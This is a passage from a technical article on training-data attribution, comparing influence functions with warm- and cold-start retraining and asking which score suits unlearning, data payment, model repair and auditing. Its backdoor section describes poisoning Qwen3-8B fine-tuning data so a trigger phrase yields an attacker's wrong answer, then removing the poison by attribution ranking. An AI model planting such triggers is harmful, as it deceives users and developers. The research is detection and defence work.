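The researchers trained the network with and without the dog and compared its losses throughout training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog helped it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, the dog worsened its predictions for the sparrow. Even with a cold start, the same example can therefore help or hurt, depending on when training stops.

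The timing of the removal also matters. In another experiment, the researchers left examples out for short periods instead of the whole run. The loss changed most when they left an example out during the period when its estimated influence peaked.

Language models may have similar periods. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile, and estimated the influence of the training data on the final model. After they adjusted for the learning rate, influence was very high for data used at the very start, low through much of the early and middle part of the run, and then gradually rose again for later data.

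They explain the pattern by gradient size. The first batches change the parameters a lot, and some of that effect lasts. Later gradients are smaller and more even, so data from the middle of the run loses more of its influence to the batches that follow.

These are estimates, and they treat the optimiser as plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues also tested this more directly by selecting training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation batch. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only during the first 4% of training, or less, gave about half of the full improvement. This is good evidence that the choice of early data has a lasting effect, though it doesn't show that any single early example does.

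If an early example does have a lasting effect, perhaps because it determined which of several solutions the network settled on, cold-start retraining would reveal it. Warm-start retraining may miss the effect, because the network can stay at that solution without the example, as it does in the two-point case. The influence function would also miss it if the final network fits the example well.

Influence functions can also be wrong in the other direction, giving a high score to an example whose effect later training has erased. Suppose each later step shrinks the change due to an early example by 0.1%. After 10,000 steps, less than 0.005% of the change remains, so a cold start without the example would produce almost the same model. But the final model may fit this example no better than one it has never seen. The example can then have a large gradient, which would give it a high influence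 score.

Further training would give a large effect because the model could still learn from the example if it saw it again. This effect is useful for choosing data for the next training run, but it doesn't measure the example's contribution to the current model.

### An example seen only in pretraining

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on customer-service conversations, and we want to know how one web page from the pretraining data affects the model's answers. The closest measurements come from Pythia, which had no later fine-tuning stage, and from tests of SOURCE on networks trained on two datasets in turn, but those tests removed groups of examples rather than single ones. The verdicts on a single page are therefore based on reasoning rather than direct measurement.

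A complete cold start would repeat pretraining without the page and then repeat the fine-tuning. Removing the page could have a large effect if it was the only source of some fact and fine-tuning did not overwrite that fact. The effect could be close to zero if other pages contained the same fact, or if fine-tuning overwrote it.

The usual cold start for a fine-tuned model keeps the pretrained weights and removes only fine-tuning data, so the estimated effect of a page seen only in pretraining is exactly zero. A warm start on the fine-tuning data also gives zero. We can't tell from either result whether the model learned anything from the page.

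Someone could instead warm-start from the fine-tuned model and train on the pretraining data, once with the page and once without it. The difference would show how the fine-tuned model responds to the page now. But a long enough run would also undo much of the fine-tuning, so the difference would increasingly measure the page's effect on a model that no longer gives customer-service answers.

To compute an influence function, we can calculate the page's gradient at the fine-tuned parameters, but because there are two datasets, we also have to choose between the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and that of the pretraining loss. Most of what the model learned in pretraining has little to do with the conversations, so the fine-tuning loss is probably almost flat in many of the directions that matter for the page. If we used its Hessian, the score would depend largely on the amount of damping.

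The pretraining loss has more curvature in those directions, but fine-tuning has moved the model away from where pretraining left it. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, the formula approximates the PBRF for the pretraining data, centred on the fine-tuned model. This estimate can show whether the model is still sensitive to the page, but it leaves out how a model pretrained without the page would have responded to the fine-tuning.

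## Which retraining question each use requires

People who ask how a web page influenced a model usually want to use the answer, for example to remove the page's effect, pay its author or correct a wrong reply. These uses call for different retraining experiments, so a score that suits one can mislead someone with another in mind.

### Unlearning and payment

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data, for instance after someone withdraws consent for its use. It usually counts as successful if training from scratch without that data could have produced the resulting model.

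Unlearning has to be judged against cold-start retraining. In the two-point model without a weight penalty, deleting example B has a warm-start effect of zero, but only because the model has kept everything it learned from B. An unlearning method that used the influence-function estimate to update the weights would also leave them unchanged.

Continuing to train without the data can work if something gradually erases its effect, as the small weight penalty did over about 5,000 steps. The choice of seed matters less for unlearning, because retraining without the data would give a different model under each seed, and any of them would meet the standard.

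Payment for data also requires the cold-start question, because it depends on what the data contributed. If payment depended on the effect of further training, a publisher could earn less the more thoroughly the model had already learned its article.

Which cold start to use depends on the contract. A price agreed before training can only reflect the average over seeds. A share of one model's revenue could be based on retraining with that model's own seed, but if training is sensitive to the seed, the publisher's income would depend partly on how the developer happened to shuffle the data.

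Some payment decisions concern the future. If a data licence is about to expire and the developer may keep the current model, whether to renew is a warm-start question, because the value of renewing is what the model could still gain from more training on the data.

### Repairing a deployed model

A developer who wants to fix a wrong prediction with a few more training steps needs to know how the existing model will respond to those steps, so a local score is appropriate. Koh and Liang suggested correcting the training examples most responsible for an error and then retraining. Schioppa and colleagues instead tried to repair individual errors with at most 50 fine-tuning steps.

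The first method took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and gave them extra weight. The second gave extra weight to the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, without changing their labels. The baseline relabelled random training examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction.

Both methods strongly outperformed the baseline for BERT on SST-2. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, training on opponents didn't work well, because only 54% of them had the label needed for the test image. Relabelling supporters raised the success rate by just 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%.

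The experiment shows that influence scores can identify examples useful for changing a prediction quickly, which is all this use requires. It doesn't show that those examples caused the errors. Many of the relabelled examples presumably had correct labels already, so the method may fix one prediction by teaching the model something false about 50 other examples. Schioppa and colleagues checked for side effects by counting how many predictions on 50 held-out examples stayed the same.

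### What an outside auditor can measure

Wei and colleagues distinguish three settings by what the person doing the attribution has. All three assume access to the training data, which many developers do not release even when they publish a model's weights.

| Setting | What the person has besides the data | What they can study |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The means to train the model again | Cold starts and everything below |
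| Checkpoints available | The final model, saved parameters or gradients, and details such as learning rates | Estimated contributions during the original run, and everything below |
| Final model only | The final model | Warm starts, further training and local estimates |

In the first setting, a same-seed cold start is possible only if someone recorded the seed and the data order. In the second, TracIn or SOURCE can estimate how an example affected the run, but nobody can check the estimate by rerunning the training. The third setting applies to an auditor who has downloaded a model from a site such as Hugging Face, and can also apply to the developer if retraining the model would cost too much.

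As Wei and colleagues point out, someone with only the final model can measure its sensitivity to an example but not the example's contribution. The two-point model shows that more computing power would not remove this limit. Training on both examples from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, and so does training from $(0,1)$. If we delete B, the first run ends at $(1,0)$ and the second still ends at $(1,1)$. B contributed 1 to the second weight in the first run and nothing to it in the second run, though both runs had the same data and final weights. No calculation that uses only those weights and that data can give the right contribution in both cases.

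Sensitivity can also be high when the contribution is zero. Wei and colleagues mention that further training could use new data. A document written after the model finished training can't have contributed to the model, but a few steps of training on the document might change the model's answers a lot. An auditor can legitimately report that sensitivity, as long as nobody reads it as evidence that the developer used the document.

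### Removing what a score finds

A local score can still be used for cold-start retraining if it is only needed to choose which examples to remove. Li and colleagues tested this by giving wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and training a ResNet-18 on the full set. They ranked the images by their estimated harm to the model's predictions on another 5,000 correctly labeled images, removed the 10% ranked most harmful, and retrained from scratch.

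| Ranking method | Measured output | Change in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, several checkpoints | Logit | +3.20 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | Loss | +1.06 |
| LiSSA, final model | Margin | +2.21 |
| LiSSA, final model | Loss | +1.40 |
| Grad-Dot, final model | Loss | +0.62 |
| Random removal | None | −1.67 |

TracIn with the logit gave the largest gain, and about 83% of the images it removed were mislabelled. But TracIn uses checkpoints from throughout the training run, so LiSSA's gain of 2.21 points is better evidence for local scores.

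The exact gains are uncertain because each is an average of only three retraining runs. Removing a random 1% of the images appeared to lower accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10% did, which is hard to explain except by noise.

Li and colleagues' other removal experiment involved a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase in a particular context was paired with an attacker's wrong answer. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of test questions that had the same trigger and context together.

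Retraining without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest for the logit of the attacker's answer gave a backdoor success rate of 5.3%, almost the same as the 5.0% from removing all the poisoned examples. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

Li and colleagues write that they retrained the model with the same seed and hyperparameters. This most naturally means a new fine-tuning run from the original Qwen3-8B weights, which would be a cold start for the fine-tuning stage. They state the starting point less clearly than for CIFAR-10, where they specify retraining from scratch.

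The simplest single-step score failed on the backdoor. With the same measured output, it placed only 22% of the poisoned examples in its top 500, and removing those 500 left the backdoor's success rate at 79.5%.

### Why finding bad examples is a weaker test

A method for finding bad examples only has to rank enough of them near the top. When Li and colleagues ranked the science questions by margin instead of logit, TracIn found 75% of the poisoned examples rather than 84%, but the success rate after retraining was 5.1%. The retraining test couldn't distinguish the two rankings.

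It may even penalise an accurate estimate of single deletions. Removing 500 random examples, about 50 of them poisoned, left the backdoor's success rate at 80.9%, so removing one poisoned example would probably have no visible effect on that rate. A perfect leave-one-out estimate could therefore give every poisoned example a score close to zero. An estimate that was wrong about single deletions but sensitive to what the poisoned examples had in common would be more useful for finding them.

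Payments depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Squaring every score in a list of positive scores would preserve the order, so a method could pass every detection test with either list. But an example with twice another's score would then earn four times as much instead of twice as much.

### What a high evaluation score shows

The same caution applies to the references that researchers use to evaluate attribution methods. A high score against a reference supports a claim about the counterfactual which that reference measures. People can't compute some references without the right access.

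| Reference | Access required | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single-example cold start | Training algorithm | The estimates predict the effects of deleting the tested examples, for one seed or on average |
| LDS | Training algorithm | Added-up scores correctly order models trained on random subsets |
| PBRF | Final model | The algorithm closely approximates a penalised local response |
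| Further training | Final model | The estimates match the model's sensitivity over a stated length of training |
| Removal and retraining | Training algorithm | The highest-ranked examples matter as a group |
| Detection or retrieval | Labels for the relevant examples | The ranking picks out those examples |

The best estimator can differ between the first two rows even if both use cold starts. In the invented case of the duplicated example, deleting one copy changes the logit by −0.70 if the other copy remains and by −6.90 if it does not. In random halves of a large dataset, the other copy is present about half the time, so removing a copy changes the logit by −3.80 on average. This average is the best additive score for each copy when predicting outputs on random halves, but it is more than five times the effect of deleting one copy from the full dataset.

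For payment, −3.80 may be the better number because the two copies' scores then add up to their joint effect, which the single-deletion effects greatly understate. An LDS evaluation on random halves is therefore closer to what some uses need than a test on single deletions, though it checks only the order of the predictions, not their size. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* that it requires hundreds of retrained models, which they consider infeasible for larger language models.

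Jiao and colleagues instead test attribution methods on practical tasks. In one task, a method chooses web text for a billion-parameter language model, which then trains on that text for 200 steps from a saved checkpoint. Because this is a short warm start, a good result shows that the chosen text helps the model at that stage, but not what any earlier text contributed.

When training started from the earlier of two checkpoints, text selected by the best attribution method gave an average accuracy of 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for random text. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages reached 47.7%. When training started from the later checkpoint, the classifier gave the best result of any method.

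Another task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues made this harder by adding examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the average score of LESS, a gradient-based method, then fell from 0.70 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, a safety classifier, fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

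WildGuard scores the conversations from their text alone, so it would give them the same scores if the model had never trained on them. Success at this task is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a method predicts the result of retraining. In a more direct check, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained, which made models safer.

The third task is to find the training documents that support a fact. Word matching can do well because the documents and the question often share names. Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced some names in the training documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a model would learn a false fact that the original wording didn't reveal. For the Pythia model, gradient similarity then ranked 49% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25, a standard word-matching formula. For Llama 3.1-8B,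 gradient similarity and a simple comparison of the model's internal representations tied at 63%.

### When better retrieval departs from the local formula

Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether word matching beats attribution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied this by changing one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that the model could learn each fact only from the documents that stated it. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, they counted how many of those documents a method ranked in its top $N$.

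As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK went from finding about 90% of them to fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC went from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the documents contained distinctive names. Yu and colleagues treat the drop as a failure of attribution, which it is if the purpose is to find every document that states the fact. But when so many documents state the same fact, even an accurate leave-one-out estimate for one of them might not stand out from those of unrelated documents.

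Part of their remedy was to change the loss behind the training documents' gradients. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}},\qquad L_{\text{NLO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.999$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient a thousandfold. Using the gradient of the negative log-odds, $L_{\text{NLO}}$, removes the factor. Yu and colleagues also averaged only the highest token scores in each document, because a few tokens often contained the relevant fact. With both changes, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

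They then tested the scores on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing dataset, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased TRAK's drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40%. With both changes, EK-FAC's drop rose from 30% to 46%.

The model was trained on cross-entropy, so the new scores are no longer first-order estimates of its response to down-weighting a document. We should therefore expect them to agree less well with the PBRF, but they were much better at finding documents whose removal mattered. Removal and retraining is thus the better test for a developer choosing what to remove, while agreement with the PBRF is the better test for someone checking a Hessian approximation.

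### What to report with a score

A reader can tell which uses an attribution score supports only if its author states the following:

- the starting point, such as random weights, a pretrained base or the trained model
- which seeds and data orders the compared runs share, and how many runs the average covers
- the number of retraining steps and the learning rate, or the damping if the score comes from a local formula
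- the intervention, including whether it removes one example or a group, and whether it deletes them or only reduces their weight
- the measured output.

The last item can decide whether a score is useful, though authors may leave it out when they use the loss by default. In the backdoor experiment, Li and colleagues measured how well TracIn separated poisoned examples from the rest, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. TracIn scored 0.87 with the logit of the attacker's answer, but only 0.10, no better than a random ranking, with the loss on the model's explanation.

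For the misread digit, a complete statement might be: "Setting this image's weight to zero and retraining for ten epochs from the same initial parameters, with the same batch order, lowers the loss on the test image by 0.01." If the number comes from an influence function, the author should call it a first-order estimate at the trained parameters, give the damping, and say which kind of retraining, if any, has confirmed it.
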